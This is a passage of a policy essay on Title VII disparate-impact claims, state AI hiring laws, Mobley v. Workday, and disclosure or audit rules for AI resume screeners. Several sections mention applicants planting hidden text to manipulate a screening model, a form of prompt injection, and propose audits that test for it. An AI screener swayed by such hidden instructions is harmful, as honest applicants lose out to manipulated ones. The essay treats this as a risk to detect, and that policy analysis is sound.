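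Title VII of the Civil Rights Act sets out three steps for a disparate-impact claim. First, the applicants must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes these steps, then argues for a narrower reading.

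The first step is the hardest for an access gap. Employers don't record who used which tool, and AI detectors make too many mistakes to supply that information. The gap may also be too small to be statistically significant. A difference between 11% and 10%, as in the last row of the table, would require about 15,000 applicants. The gap could also be reversed, since AI tools help people who write in a second language.

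The employer could also argue that applicants' own choices caused the gap. The best reply is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the doctrine. Duke Power required a high school diploma, which had little to do with the work and which black applicants were less likely to have. The company hadn't caused the inequality in schooling, but its requirement turned that inequality into a barrier to employment. A screener that rewards one tool's prose does the same with unequal access to tools. The analogy is weaker for hidden text, because a court is unlikely to sympathise with applicants who say they are at a disadvantage because their group cheats less often.

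The later steps favour applicants more. A preference for one model's prose is hard to justify as necessary for any business, although an employer would defend the screener as a whole. Employers could also delete hidden text before scoring, choose a screener that is more neutral between writing tools, or adopt the two-ticket scheme. Such alternatives matter because a federal appeals court recently ruled against the plaintiffs in *Bomar v. Board of Education* partly because they hadn't identified one, according to Constangy's *Disparate impact liability*.

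Federal agencies are now unlikely to bring such a case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact in September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. In the office's view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and applicants must prove that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the gap. An employer could argue that unequal access to writing tools is an outside factor. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines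 on hiring practices.

But the opinion doesn't bind courts, which still apply the traditional test, according to Constangy. States also have their own laws. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* explains that California's civil rights rules have covered automated hiring since October 2025. Those rules make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence.

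*Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard it is to bring such a claim on behalf of many people. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability, and in June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and bar the other claims from proceeding as class actions. Workday argues that its customers decide which features to switch on and how to configure them.

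That argument would be even stronger against a claim about writing tools. Pagan and colleagues found that a screener's preferences can change when it is given the CV as well as the letter, so the same software might disadvantage a group at one employer and not at the next. Plaintiffs would probably do better to sue one large employer and ask an expert to rerun its past applications with different tools.

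### What applicants' advocates and employers want

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, argues that civil rights law already provides the right question to ask of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Her question applies to gaming as well as bias, because a screener that rewards hidden text doesn't measure what the job requires. But an applicant can't ask it if she doesn't know that software rejected her.

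Vendors object that these laws target the wrong party. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators should settle developers' responsibilities, rather than courts stretching a decades-old law. This is a fair point about the FCRA, which Congress wrote with files of collected facts in mind. It is less persuasive as a general defence, because the employer often can't see how the vendor's model works, and if neither has to explain a rejection, the applicant has nobody to ask.

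Employers' strongest objection is that disclosure helps people cheat. The lending experiment in Kenya suggests that the harm from disclosure depends on the criteria, and can be modest if a screener chooses them well. Employers are also unsure what the law requires. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that some state laws may still require them to collect data on hiring outcomes by group while the federal government attacks the reason for collecting it.

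### Criteria, reasons or test results

Lawmakers who want to reduce the access gap can require a screener to disclose its criteria in advance, its reasons after a decision, or the results of tests on how easily applicants can manipulate it.

Disclosing criteria helps most when people haven't yet applied, and it reaches those who would never think to ask. It works well for criteria that are hard to fake, but for free text it mostly shows applicants which words to use.

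Giving applicants reasons after a decision reveals less about the screening at one time and can expose mistakes, such as a parser that missed a degree. But the reasons come too late for the place they applied for, and can't show that a rival cheated. Giving reasons automatically, as in Colorado, is fairer than giving them on request, because the people who know least about screening are also the least likely to know they have a right to ask.

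Disclosing test results would address the unfairness most directly. An auditor could take 1,000 past applications and make new versions with the same facts, some with hidden text and others written with several common writing tools. Suppose 15 decisions change when the auditor resubmits the files untouched, 18 change with hidden text and 60 change with a different writing tool. The employer would learn that hidden text has little effect but the choice of tool changes about 45 decisions in 1,000 beyond the 15 that change anyway. Publishing those totals would show applicants how much their choice of tool matters without revealing which one to buy.

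This kind of testing covers only the manipulations the auditor thinks of, and a vendor could tune its product to the test. It also doesn't tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Publishing a very bad result might attract cheats, so a regulator should probably give the employer time to fix the problem first. For screeners that read free text, however, this testing seems the most useful of the three, because employers could use it to compare products and it exposes advantages that a bias audit can't detect.

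No law yet requires employers to publish such results. In *AI Prompt Injections*, the law firm Mintz advises employers to test their screeners regularly for manipulated outcomes and keep records. Colorado's attorney general asked for comments on whether developers should have to disclose which tests they ran, how they ran them, and what they found, according to Ogletree Deakins. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them to withstand inputs meant to cause mistakes, and to tell the organisations that use them how robust they proved in testing. This duty should cover hidden text, but probably not a fluent letter from a better writing tool, since that isn't an attack. The Act doesn't require anyone to pass the test results on to applicants.
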